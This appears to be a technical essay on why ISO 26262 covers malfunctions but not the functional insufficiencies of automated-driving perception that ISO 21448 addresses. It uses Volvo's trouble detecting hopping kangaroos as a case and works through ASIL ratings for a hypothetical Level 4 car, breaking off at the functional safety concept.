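# Why ISO 26262 does not cover functional insufficiencies in automated driving

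## Background: functional safety, automated driving and the kangaroo case

ISO 26262 is the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic (E/E) systems, including their software, malfunction. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the second in December 2018. Carmakers apply it when developing brakes, steering, airbags and, more recently, the computers that drive automated cars. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Anyone judging a claim that an automated car is safe needs to know which standard the claim is based on, because a car with no faults can still drive into an animal that its software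 cannot recognise.

### Faults, errors and failures

ISO adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The guidelines to ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), give several reasons why IEC 61508 did not fit cars. IEC 61508 was written for systems like industrial plants, where engineers list the hazards and then reduce them, sometimes with a separate protection system. That separation is not always possible in a car, because its safety depends on how the control systems themselves behave. IEC 61508 is also meant for one-off or low-volume systems, which engineers build, install and then validate on site. A carmaker has to validate its design before series production starts, and any mistake it misses is then repeated in every car.

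Both standards are based on a distinction between a fault, an error and a failure. For example, a crack in a wheel-speed sensor's solder joint is a fault, an abnormal condition in a part. When the joint opens, the brake computer reads a speed of zero for a wheel that is turning, and that false value is the error. If the computer then releases the brake on that wheel, as it would if the wheel had locked, the brake stops doing its job, which is the failure. ISO treats a failure of one component as a fault of the larger system that contains it. At the vehicle level, only some failures become hazards, depending on the surroundings. ISO's example is a car that bucks (jerks suddenly) as it starts to cross an intersection. The same jerk in an empty car park would probably harm nobody.

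The cracked joint is a random hardware fault. Nobody can predict which car's joint will crack, but engineers can estimate how often such joints crack per billion hours of operation and design for that rate. A systematic fault comes from a mistake in specification, design or production. If a programmer writes the cruise control to expect miles per hour when the sensor sends kilometres per hour, every car with that software has the fault from its first day, and the fault appears whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. All software faults are systematic because software does not wear out. Some hardware faults are systematic too.

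An airbag shows how engineers deal with both kinds of fault. The hazard in ISO's guidelines is that the bag inflates when it should not. One remedy is to fit two independent accelerometers, pointing along different axes, and two firing circuits that must both close before the bag inflates. A single broken accelerometer then cannot set it off, but two working ones still could, perhaps at a deep pothole, if their software shares the same badly chosen crash threshold. Duplication alone is a poor defence against systematic faults, and for these ISO 26262 relies mostly on requirements for how a company specifies, designs, reviews and tests.

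All of this works best when someone can write down the correct behaviour in advance. That is fairly easy for an airbag, which should inflate only in a crash that calls for it, but much harder for driving.

### How an automated car drives

Engineers usually describe automated driving in three stages: sense, plan and act. Cameras, radars and often lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Software uses the data to detect objects, classify them (as cars, pedestrians or animals, for example), and estimate their distance and speed. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the steering, brakes and motor carry them out. Each stage depends on the one before. If the perception software places an animal at 50 metres when it stands at 30, the planner will brake too late even if it has no flaw of its own.

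A learned model now does much of the interpreting. Developers collect and label a large number of images rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They then run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The model tends to do well on images that resemble the training data. On an out-of-distribution input, which does not resemble that data, it may miss the object altogether or assign it to the wrong class with high confidence. These errors do not come from a mistake in the code. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) lists failures to perceive the surroundings correctly, and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, among the causes of danger in systems that are free of faults. It adds that these causes matter particularly where a system uses machine learning.

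The damage a perception mistake can do depends on whether a human is watching the road. SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels, which ISO 21448 adopts. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving. At Level 1 the system shares steering and speed control with the driver. At Level 2 the system controls both, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. From Level 3 the system also monitors the road, though at Level 3 a user must stay ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no such user and handles problems itself, stopping the car if necessary, but it works only under certain conditions. Level 5 has no such limits. The term "automated driving system" (ADS) usually refers to a system at Levels 3 to 5.

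A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it is designed to work. These may concern place, time of day, weather, speed or the range of the car's sensors. For example, an ODD might be limited to motorways in daylight at no more than 100 km/h. An ODD can include things its writer did not consider. "Rural highways in New South Wales" includes kangaroos, even if nobody at the company thought of them.

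### A second standard for systems without faults

ISO first addressed this kind of gap in 2019 with ISO/PAS 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The full standard replaced it in June 2022, extending the scope to every level of driving automation and adding a clause on what a manufacturer must do once customers are using the function.

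Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a weakness that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. ISO distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour under some condition. In one of ISO's examples, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation with the same effect, such as too little sensor range or computing capacity. Either kind can have no effect for years, until the vehicle meets a particular circumstance on the road, called the triggering condition.

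### Volvo and the kangaroos

Collisions with kangaroos are common in Australia. Sources citing the NRMA, a motorists' association, give figures from 16,000 to more than 20,000 a year. Volvo's Large Animal Detection, part of its City Safety automatic emergency braking system, looked as though it might help. A radar in the grille scans for moving objects while a camera in the windscreen determines which way they are moving. Volvo Cars put the computer's reaction time at 0.05 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a human. A car at 100 km/h travels about 32 metres in the time saved.

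Volvo had done its animal research in Sweden, on moose, reindeer and cows. According to GoAuto's *Volvo readying roo recognition* (2013), a Volvo manager visiting Adelaide in February 2013 expected little trouble with local animals because the system would only need calibration. Martin Magnusson, a Volvo safety engineer, was more cautious in an interview from about the same time, CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*. He said the first version would leave out kangaroos because moose and cows cause the worst injuries. Adding kangaroos would mean collecting data on them in their natural surroundings and training the system on it. The image processing would also have to allow for an animal that jumps, whereas pedestrians "keep on the surface". When asked whether teaching the system one species at a time was inefficient, he said that a car must not brake hard for a flying plastic bag.

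In the last quarter of 2015, Volvo sent a team to the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos. Eighteen months later the work was unfinished. Volvo's system used the ground as its reference for distance, and David Pickett, technical manager of Volvo Australia, told ABC News (2017) that a kangaroo in mid-hop "actually looks like it's further away" and then looks closer when it lands. Pickett added that the engineers first had to get the system to identify a kangaroo at all, since the animal's shape changes when it sits, stands or moves.

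A hop can make a camera-based system overestimate the distance to a kangaroo. If a camera is at height *h* above a flat road and its line of sight to an animal's feet dips below the horizontal by an angle θ, software that assumes the feet are on the road will compute a distance of *h* / tan θ. When the feet are at height *z* and the animal is at true distance *D*, the line of sight dips less steeply and the computed distance becomes *D* × *h* / (*h* − *z*). With the camera at 1.3 metres, the animal 30 metres ahead and its feet half a metre up, the result is about 49 metres. A car at 100 km/h covers the true distance in 1.1 seconds and the computed one in nearly 1.8, so a function set to brake 1.5 seconds before impact would not brake until the kangaroo came down. These dimensions are assumptions, and Pickett described only the principle of Volvo's method. He also did not explain why the radar,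 which can measure range directly, failed to correct the camera's estimate.

Moose stay roughly level with the surface they walk on, so they had given the engineers no reason to doubt the ground reference. *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* (Gilboy, 2017) pointed out that this hid the weakness during the Swedish tests. Magnusson already knew of the problem, however, and had described it to a journalist years before.

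Gilboy's headline was typical of the coverage, and it misdescribes what Volvo was testing. The company's own announcement of the Tidbinbilla research concerned automatic braking that grew out of City Safety, a technology "not designed to take responsibility away from drivers". Despite its headline, BBC News' *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos* is about Large Animal Detection in the 2017 S90 and XC90, ordinary models with a driver at the wheel. One article, Just Auto's *Saving Skippy why Volvo’s AD prototypes are confused by roos*, does describe autonomous XC90 prototypes testing in the reserve, but it also calls the kangaroo technology an evolution of the City Safety fitted to production cars. Some test vehicles may have carried more equipment than a customer could buy, but the function under test was almost certainly a driver-assistance feature still in development.

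Volvo responded similarly to the headlines. "A driverless car does not yet exist," Kevin McCann, head of Volvo Australia, told the Guardian, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Volvo's self-driving car technology meets formidable foe in Australia's kangaroo* (2017). He called kangaroo recognition part of developing such a car and expected a solution by 2020. Pickett said the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia, though Volvo had to solve it before they arrived. Neither man gave a detection rate, so the case illustrates a mechanism but does not show how often it would cause a crash.

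It is unclear whether Volvo ever finished its work on kangaroo detection. One of its owner's manuals, Volvo Cars' *Detecting obstacles with City Safety*, warns that the system cannot detect large animals that are running or moving fast, or that face towards or away from the car. Those limits rule out most kangaroos on a highway. A Volvo manual for newer models still lists the size and speed of animals among the limits on detection. A recent software update for the EX60, EX90 and ES90 warns drivers of larger animals by the roadside, and Autocar's *New Volvos now able to warn other cars of animals, cyclists* gives deer and sheep as examples. Mahindra has a system that detects cattle, but kangaroo detection was still only a possibility when Cars24's *Mahindra’s ADAS can detect cattle, could it work for kangaroos in Australia?* appeared.

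The kangaroo case illustrates both kinds of functional insufficiency in ISO 21448. If the specification covered moose, deer and cattle but not kangaroos, it was insufficient for Australia, just like the specification that omitted the uncommon road sign. Measuring distance from the ground was a performance insufficiency, and would have remained one even if the specification had included kangaroos. Volvo could still reasonably sell the feature in a car with a driver, because it helped with moose, the manual stated its limits, and the driver could brake when the feature did not.

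A Level 4 car with the same perception software would have no driver supervising it. It would reach the kangaroo at speed even though the camera delivered a sharp picture, the processor ran the code as written, and the brakes worked. In 2017, ISO 26262 had been out for six years, but ISO 21448 did not yet exist, even as a preliminary specification. This raises the question of which standard was responsible for a hazard that arose when nothing in the car was broken.

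## Reading the scope of ISO 26262: what counts as a malfunction

Under ISO 26262, a fully working car that drives into a kangaroo it cannot recognise does not present a hazard. This follows from a chain of definitions in Part 1, the standard's vocabulary, not from a judgement that such a collision is harmless. This exclusion is easy to miss because most of the chain would apply to any accident.

### The chain of definitions

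*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) lists the definitions from the 2018 edition. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Harm means physical injury or damage to people's health, so a crash into a tree that wrecks the car but hurts no one causes no harm in this sense.

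Nothing so far excludes a collision with a kangaroo from the scope of ISO 26262. A driverless car that hits a large animal at 100 km/h may injure its passengers, and an engineer can ask how often that will happen and how severe the injuries will be without knowing why the car failed to brake.

ISO 26262 limits hazards to potential sources of harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item". An item is the system, or combination of systems, to which a company applies the standard. It might be a single emergency braking function, though Koopman and Widen treat a whole automated vehicle and its supporting infrastructure as one item. Malfunctioning behaviour is either a failure of the item or behaviour unintended "with respect to its design intent".

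Suppose a manufacturer designs a car to brake for moose, deer and cattle, and the car does not brake for a kangaroo. No component has failed, and the behaviour is not unintended with respect to the design intent, because the design did not cover kangaroos. Under ISO 26262, there is therefore no malfunctioning behaviour and no hazard. If a loose connector had frozen the camera's picture just before the car reached a deer, the same lack of braking would have been a malfunction, and there would have been a hazard.

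The later steps of the standard all require a hazard. A hazardous event is the combination of a hazard and an operational situation, such as driving on a highway at dusk. Severity is an estimate of the harm that could occur in such an event. Exposure concerns whether the vehicle is in a situation that would be dangerous if it coincided with "the failure mode under analysis". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) points out that this wording ties exposure to functional safety. An engineer who has not identified a failure mode therefore cannot rate exposure.

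A note to the definition of hazard explicitly restricts that definition to the scope of the ISO 26262 series and gives the general meaning as a potential source of harm. Putze and colleagues observe that ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards on terminology, uses the same general meaning. The narrow definition determines which sources of harm the standard deals with, but it is not evidence that the remaining sources are small.

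Koopman and Widen find an implicit assumption behind the chain that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. They also find no explicit requirement to consider risks from anything other than a departure from that intent, and they go on to propose a broader definition of safety.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, a motorway traffic-jam function for speeds up to 60 km/h, and gives the example of a pothole. Work under ISO 26262 begins with an item definition, which describes what the item is supposed to do. If the definition requires the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, engineers will ask what happens when that function fails and write safety requirements to deal with the failure. But driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction if the definition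 leaves out road surfaces, so engineers derive no safety requirement and build no safety mechanism for it.

### The exclusion of nominal performance

According to the scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2011), the standard "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", such as active and passive safety systems, brake systems and adaptive cruise control, even if dedicated performance standards exist for them.

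Nominal performance is how well a system does its job when nothing in it is broken. In a made-up example, an adaptive cruise control can brake at up to 3 m/s² and detects a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. At 100 km/h, the car needs about 129 metres to stop at that rate. If the driver does nothing, the car will hit the lorry at about 47 km/h, even though every part is working to specification. ISO 26262 covers software faults that could make this system accelerate towards the lorry, but not whether 3 m/s² and 100 metres are good enough, which is a question of nominal performance.

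The 2018 edition has a shorter version, without the examples or the remark about performance standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers the concept phase and therefore the hazard analysis, states that "This document does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems." The same sentence appears in Part 10, the guidelines.

ISO deleted the sentence excluding nominal performance from Part 1 in the second edition, as its marked-up comparison of the two editions, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), shows. The deletion is weak evidence that ISO 26262 now covers perception, because the exclusion still stands in the part that governs hazard analysis, and Part 1 still limits the standard to possible hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. Given how ISO defines a hazard, the exclusion adds almost nothing to that limit anyway. ISO did extend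 the range of vehicles in 2018, from passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg to series-production road vehicles in general, including trucks, buses and motorcycles but not mopeds.

The scope similarly excludes fire, smoke, electric shock and several other dangers unless malfunctioning behaviour directly causes them. For example, it covers a battery fire caused by a charge controller failing to cut off the current, but not an identical fire caused by a weakness in the battery's chemistry. Throughout ISO 26262, the cause of a danger determines whether it is in scope, however severe the injury.

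### How ISO 21448 divides the causes

The introduction to ISO 21448, the later companion standard, describes the ISO 26262 series in similar terms. It states that the series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that lead to hazards by making the system deviate from that functionality. ISO then assigns the possible causes of a hazardous event to different standards, as summarised here.

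| Cause of the hazardous event | Where ISO places it |
|---|---|
| Faults in E/E systems | ISO 26262 |
| Functional insufficiencies, with those of AI-based algorithms listed separately | ISO 21448 |
| Poor design of the interface with the user, for example one that confuses or overloads the driver | ISO 21448 and a European statement of principles on such interfaces |
| The technology itself, for example a lidar beam that damages eyes | Specific standards such as IEC 60825 |
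| Reasonably foreseeable misuse by the user or other road users | ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 |
| An attack on a security vulnerability | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Active infrastructure, communication between vehicles, and external systems | ISO 21448, ISO 20077, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 |
| The vehicle's surroundings, such as other road users, weather and electromagnetic interference | ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and standards on electrical disturbances |

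For the kangaroo, the rows on functional insufficiencies list only ISO 21448. The last row, on the vehicle's surroundings, also applies to an animal on the road, but there ISO lists both standards without explaining which cases each one covers. Their scopes suggest how to divide the cases. Interference that corrupts a signal inside the car produces a fault, which belongs to ISO 26262. Rain that hides a pedestrian from a working camera produces no fault, so it belongs to ISO 21448, as does a kangaroo in front of a working camera.

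To cover such cases, ISO had to change the definition of a hazard. ISO 21448 replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so a hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level. This removes the need for a fault, but neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour". Putze and colleagues tried to reconstruct its meaning from the rest of ISO 21448 and found the definitions circular. The diagrams present hazardous behaviour as the result of a functional insufficiency activated by a triggering condition, but the definitions of both those terms refer back to hazardous behaviour. They suggest starting from the general definition of a hazard in Guide 51 and calling behaviour hazardous if it can lead to one. This circularity makes it harder to say exactly what ISO 21448 covers, particularly for anyone trying to quantify it, but it does not bring these cases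 within the scope of ISO 26262.

### Why ISO drew the line at faults

The approach came from industrial plants. Under IEC 61508, engineers start with the "equipment under control", such as a chemical reactor and the control system that runs it, and add measures to reduce its risks. These might include an electronic safety function that shuts the reactor down when the pressure rises too far, a mechanical safety valve, or a wall around the plant. The equipment does the useful work, and the safety function only has to step in when there is danger, so the main worry is that it will fail to operate when needed.

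The airbag example in Part 10 shows how ISO applied the pattern to cars. Engineers start with the hazard of unwanted inflation and derive the safety goal that the airbag deploys only in a crash that requires it. The duplicated accelerometers and firing circuits serve that goal. Nobody in the example works out which crashes require an airbag, so the meaning of "requires" has to come from the people who specified the airbag.

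It was reasonable for ISO 26262 to leave nominal performance to carmakers, who had long experience of deciding when airbags should fire. ISO still relies on this experience in ISO 21448, which is not intended for existing functions, such as airbags and stability control, that have well-established and well-trusted methods of verification and validation. The newer standard is for functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to interpret the situation around the car. So neither standard examines the nominal performance of an airbag in any depth, because the industry already had other ways of doing so.

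Most importantly, a human driver was doing the perceiving. Werling and colleagues show how this helped with a lane-keeping system. If the system suddenly applies extreme steering torque, the driver cannot hold the car even with both hands on the wheel. This calls for a safety mechanism at ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four levels, but the mechanism can be a simple limit on steering force, which requires no understanding of the road. The car may still drift gently out of its lane because the system has misread the markings, but the driver will probably correct that, and ISO 26262 usually requires only ordinary quality management. Developers can then use ISO 21448 to set an acceptable rate for the remaining failures, such as one every 1,000 hours, and test for it on the road.

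In this arrangement, perception is needed only for the part of the problem that is not very dangerous. Werling and colleagues explain that the arrangement stops working from Level 3 upwards because the driver is no longer a dependable fallback. A limit on steering force, for example, does not help when the car fails to detect a pedestrian. Safety now depends heavily on both the absence of faults and the performance of every component that detects a dangerous situation or reacts to it.

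The dates fit this account. ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011, when cars on sale still relied on a driver to watch the road, so the standard could focus on internal malfunctions. Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016, according to Putze and colleagues. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) calls functional safety "inward looking" because it concentrates on malfunctioning components within the automation system.

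#### Whether other industries also take the requirements as given

ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 both derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis, but ISO 26262's definition of a hazard excludes dangers that arise without a malfunction. IEC 61508 does not exclude them at this stage, because its analysis starts from the hazards of the equipment. Under IEC 61508, a machine that can crush someone's hand while running exactly as designed has a hazard from the outset. *IEC61508 Guide* explains that the engineer derives what a safety function must do from the hazard analysis and how reliably it must do it from the risk assessment. IEC (2022) gives the example of a machine that carries a patient, where a valve closes and brings the machine to a safe stop if its speed exceeds a set limit. The engineers must still be able to state what the added safety function should do, which is easier for a speed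 limit than for recognising animals.

Aviation divides the work between documents. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, takes requirements as given, as its predecessor DO-178B did. "DO-178B is about correctness, not safety," wrote John Rushby of the research institute SRI International in *Aircraft Software Certification*. Safety analysis ends once engineers have the requirements for a system or subsystem, and the software team's job is to build software that meets them. Aircraft developers have other procedures, ARP4754A and ARP4761, for the level above. Putze and colleagues describe these as addressing both functional safety and matters comparable to safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Before ISO 21448, the car industry had a standard for building the specified function correctly but no general standard for checking whether that function was safe to specify.

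### Is a missing animal a systematic fault?

An objection to this reading comes from ISO 26262 itself. Part 10 attributes systematic faults to "design or specification issues", and leaving kangaroos out of a specification looks very much like a specification issue. The sequence is then the same as for the cracked solder joint. The omission is the fault, the software's incorrect assessment that the road is clear is the error, and the car's not braking is the failure. As with any systematic fault, every copy of the car has the problem from its first day. If this is right, ISO 26262 already covered the kangaroo problem, and ISO 21448 only adds advice on how to find it.

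The argument's strength depends on where the omission occurred. Suppose the vehicle-level specification requires the car to brake for any large animal found in the countries where it is sold, but a supplier copies its list of animals from a Swedish project. The list conflicts with the specification, and a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the two. This is an ordinary systematic fault, and ISO 26262 has many methods for dealing with it.

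Suppose the vehicle-level specification itself lists only moose, deer and cattle. The supplier's list matches it, the code implements the list, and the tests confirm the code. A reviewer has no higher-level document to compare it with. Calling this a specification issue means saying that a specification can be at fault even when everyone followed it and it doesn't contradict itself. That is a sensible use of the term, but it would require applying ISO 26262 to the starting point that Werling and colleagues say the standard assumes to be safe.

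A defender of the objection can reply that the company's real design intent was a car that does not hit animals, and that the list of animals was a poor attempt at describing one. On this reading, every collision with an animal is unintended behaviour, so every failure to detect a kangaroo is a malfunction. The same reasoning would cover performance insufficiencies, such as Volvo's trouble measuring the distance to an animal in mid-hop.

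Experienced engineers hold a similar view. Werling and colleagues write that "the intended behavior of the system is certainly not to misdetect a pedestrian". They add that outside the car industry, functional safety includes both sensor insufficiencies and the definition of a safe function. They found the industry's use of "functional safety" and "safety of the intended functionality" so misleading at Level 3 and above that they avoided both terms in their framework. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) takes a middle position. It treats functional insufficiencies of components as a subject of both standards, but considers ISO 26262's coverage of those in AI components insufficient.

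ISO 21448 offers some evidence against such a broad reading. It describes intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal, "considering capability limitations due to inherent characteristics" of the components and technology. Under this description, a camera that can recognise animals at 80 metres still behaves as intended when it misses one at 120. However, ISO 21448 is the newer standard, and it describes "intended behaviour", while ISO 26262 uses "design intent". The description shows how ISO came to see the matter, but it cannot settle what the wording of ISO 26262 meant in 2011.

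ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. It treats them separately because addressing them requires measures that are specific to ISO 21448 and complement those of ISO 26262. This is a practical reason for having two standards, and it does not settle whether the objectors have misread the definitions.

### What the label changes

There is a good practical reason not to count every missed detection as a malfunction. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that an automated car detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre along the road. If every miss is a malfunction, every miss found in testing points to a systematic fault, which developers would usually trace to its cause and remove. A programmer can permanently fix a units error in cruise-control software. Developers can retrain a learned detector on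 images of the pedestrian it missed, but it will still fail on some other combination of clothing, light and posture. No current perception system can meet the requirement with probability 1, so intensive testing will always produce violations. Werling and colleagues consider this the most significant obstacle to using ISO 26262 for automated driving.

Engineers therefore have to decide how many misses are acceptable and gather evidence that the detector stays below that number. The probabilistic targets in ISO 26262 are for random hardware faults, and perception needs a different kind of evidence. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors face 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them respectively. The estimated probability of a miss at the next encounter is then 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. In general, *k* misses in *n* encounters give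 (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), if there was no reason beforehand to favour one miss rate over another. Even the sensor with a perfect record gets an estimate of about 0.1%, because 1,000 successes are not enough to rule out a small weakness. The estimate also applies only to conditions that the encounters represent, so a thousand encounters in Sweden provide little evidence about Australia.

Still, part of the dispute is only about words. A company could record the missing kangaroo as a systematic fault, then film kangaroos, retrain its detector, measure how often it still misses them and decide whether that rate is acceptable. Its cars would be no less safe than if it had called the problem a functional insufficiency, and its paperwork might be simpler. Werling and colleagues agree that faults and performance problems need different measures, but say that large parts of the development work are identical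 or could be merged. Keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra effort. They also warn of responsibility gaps where standards meet, because each team may assume the other has dealt with a problem.

Werling and colleagues give an example of such a gap within the scope of ISO 26262. The standard requires a company to validate its functional and technical safety concepts, which in an automated car may depend on sensors. They could not determine how to do this with the measures in ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy. So even a company that accepts ISO's division and applies both standards in full cannot completely separate the two subjects.

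Calling the kangaroo case a systematic fault matters if the company then applies only the measures that ISO 26262 provides for such faults, which are largely reviews, design rules and tests against requirements. These can catch the supplier's outdated list but will probably miss the omission of kangaroos from the vehicle-level specification. The company may also be tempted to rewrite a requirement that its detector cannot meet. For example, it could change "detect large animals" to "detect moose, deer and cattle standing on the road in daylight". The detector would then pass its tests and match the design intent, but it could still fail to detect a kangaroo.

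A safety case can have the same limit. ISO 26262 defines it as an argument that functional safety has been achieved, meaning that malfunctions pose no unreasonable risk. A note to the definition, reproduced on the glossary page *ISO 26262 용어*, allows but does not require a company to extend the safety case beyond the standard's scope. Someone assessing an automated car from an ISO 26262 safety case should first read the item definition to see which animals, road surfaces and weather the manufacturer intended the car to handle, and then look for a separate argument that this range of conditions was enough.

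## Working through ISO 26262 for a failed camera and for an unfamiliar animal

Suppose a company builds a Level 4 car to carry passengers on rural highways in New South Wales, in daylight at up to 100 km/h. A forward camera feeds a computer that detects obstacles. A simpler backup camera and computer can only steer the car to the roadside and stop it. The hazard is that the car does not brake for an obstacle in its path. The company can apply ISO 26262 to this hazard twice, first assuming that the main computer breaks, then assuming that everything works and the obstacle is a kangaroo. The car and its figures are invented, but the steps come from the standard.

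### From the item definition to the ASIL

Part 3 of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) starts with the item definition, followed by the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which ends in safety goals, and finally the functional safety concept. According to the company's item definition, the system detects vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, moose, deer and cattle on the road ahead and brakes for them in time. The list of animals comes from an earlier project in Sweden.

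The HARA starts from malfunctions. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) worked through an example for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. They applied the first edition of the standard to a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. For each steering command, they considered what would happen if the system did not give it, gave it too early or too late, held it for too long or too short a time, or steered too much or too little. Doing the same for a braking command identifies the hazard here, "no braking when the car needs to brake".

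Engineers then combine the hazard with driving situations and rate each combination on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure describes how likely the car is to be in the situation, regardless of how likely the equipment is to fail, and runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

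Hitting a stationary lorry at 100 km/h could easily kill the passengers, so the severity is S3. Traffic ahead is part of almost every journey, so the exposure is E4. Nobody in the car can be expected to brake, so the controllability is C3. The engineers look up the three ratings in a table to find the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). This is the S3 part of the table, as Becker and colleagues reproduce it.

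| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low probability) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management, meaning that the company's ordinary quality processes are enough. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the ASIL in the table depends only on the sum of the ratings, provided none of them is zero. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The lorry scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so the hazard gets ASIL D.

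If the engineers consider large animals separately and rate the exposure at E2, the sum falls to 8 and the ASIL to B, although the crash is just as severe. At E1, the ASIL would be A. Becker and colleagues explain that a low ASIL for an S3 hazard reflects lower exposure or better controllability.

Giving rare situations a lower risk rating makes sense for faults. A computer that breaks at a random moment is unlikely to break just as an animal steps onto the road, so the two small probabilities multiply. A weakness in recognising animals is always present, so it can cause a crash whenever such an animal appears. Rarity still makes these crashes less frequent, but it also tends to make each encounter more dangerous, because developers have fewer pictures of a rare animal to train the system on.

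The lower rating for animals does not automatically apply to the camera computer. ISO 26262 requires engineers to give each hazard the highest ASIL found in any situation, and this computer has to detect lorries as well as animals, so it gets ASIL D. The lower rating would matter if the company treated animal detection as a separate function with its own hazard. Someone assessing a HARA should therefore check how finely the company has divided the driving situations, since narrower situations are rarer and can receive a lower ASIL.

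### Controllability when nobody is driving

The first edition, as quoted by Becker and colleagues, defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved". These can be passengers or people near the car as well as the driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes the person involved as an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training. A passenger in a driverless car may be blind or may never have learned to drive. According to the paper, controllability can therefore be expected to rise to C3 in general from Level 3 upwards.

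Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability for automated vehicles, particularly at Levels 4 and 5. They chose C3 for both levels because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. They also did not count on other systems to handle the failure, since no rule required a car to have any.

Their results show how much an attentive driver can lower the rating. If the lane-centring system steers too little and the car drifts out of its lane, the hazard is ASIL B at Level 1, and also at Level 2 with an attentive driver. It is ASIL D at Level 2 with an inattentive driver, and at every higher level. One study they cite found that a distracted driver takes about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and others suggest that attention takes about 10 seconds to return to the road. At 100 km/h, the car travels 19 metres in 0.7 seconds and 278 metres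 in 10 seconds. Steering too much is ASIL D at every level, even with an attentive driver.

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) applies the procedure to a real Level 4 use, an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on a motorway's hard shoulder. The paper attributes the exceptionally high demands on the system to the lack of human supervision.

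Rating everything C3 is cautious, but it gives a car that can stop itself after a failure the same rating as one that cannot. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a crew. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing controllability with "transferability", the car's ability to hand over safely and in time from its main driving function to a fallback. The transferability classes run from T0, for a seamless handover with full redundancy, to T3, for no workable fallback.

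The assigned class depends on the lower confidence bound of the fallback's success rate, for a stated type of fault and stated driving conditions. Shinde and colleagues compare the class claimed for the design with the class the evidence supports. If the claimed class is T0 but the car stops in its lane because the shoulder is blocked, the evidence might support only T2. They would treat a gap of two classes as invalidating the claim under those conditions, unless the company changes the design or the operational design domain (ODD).

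This would be better evidence about the invented car's backup than a blanket C3 rating. But using it to lower an ASIL is risky, because the fallback is also an electronic system and may share a fault with the system it is meant to replace. Shinde and colleagues offer their classes as supplementary evidence and say companies would have to calibrate the thresholds.

The proposal offers little help with kangaroos. The fallbacks that Shinde and colleagues describe activate when the main driving function fails or the car leaves its validated ODD, and neither happens when a fault-free computer overlooks an animal on a road where the company meant the car to drive. Their other new measure, "predictability", concerns how well pedestrians, cyclists and drivers can anticipate what the car will do.

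### The camera computer fails

The engineers must write at least one safety goal for every hazardous event with an ASIL. Here the goal, rated ASIL D, is that the car brakes in time for an obstacle in its path. ISO's guidelines (2018) describe the functional safety concept as a statement of the functionality that will achieve the goal, and the technical safety concept as a statement of how hardware and software will implement that functionality.

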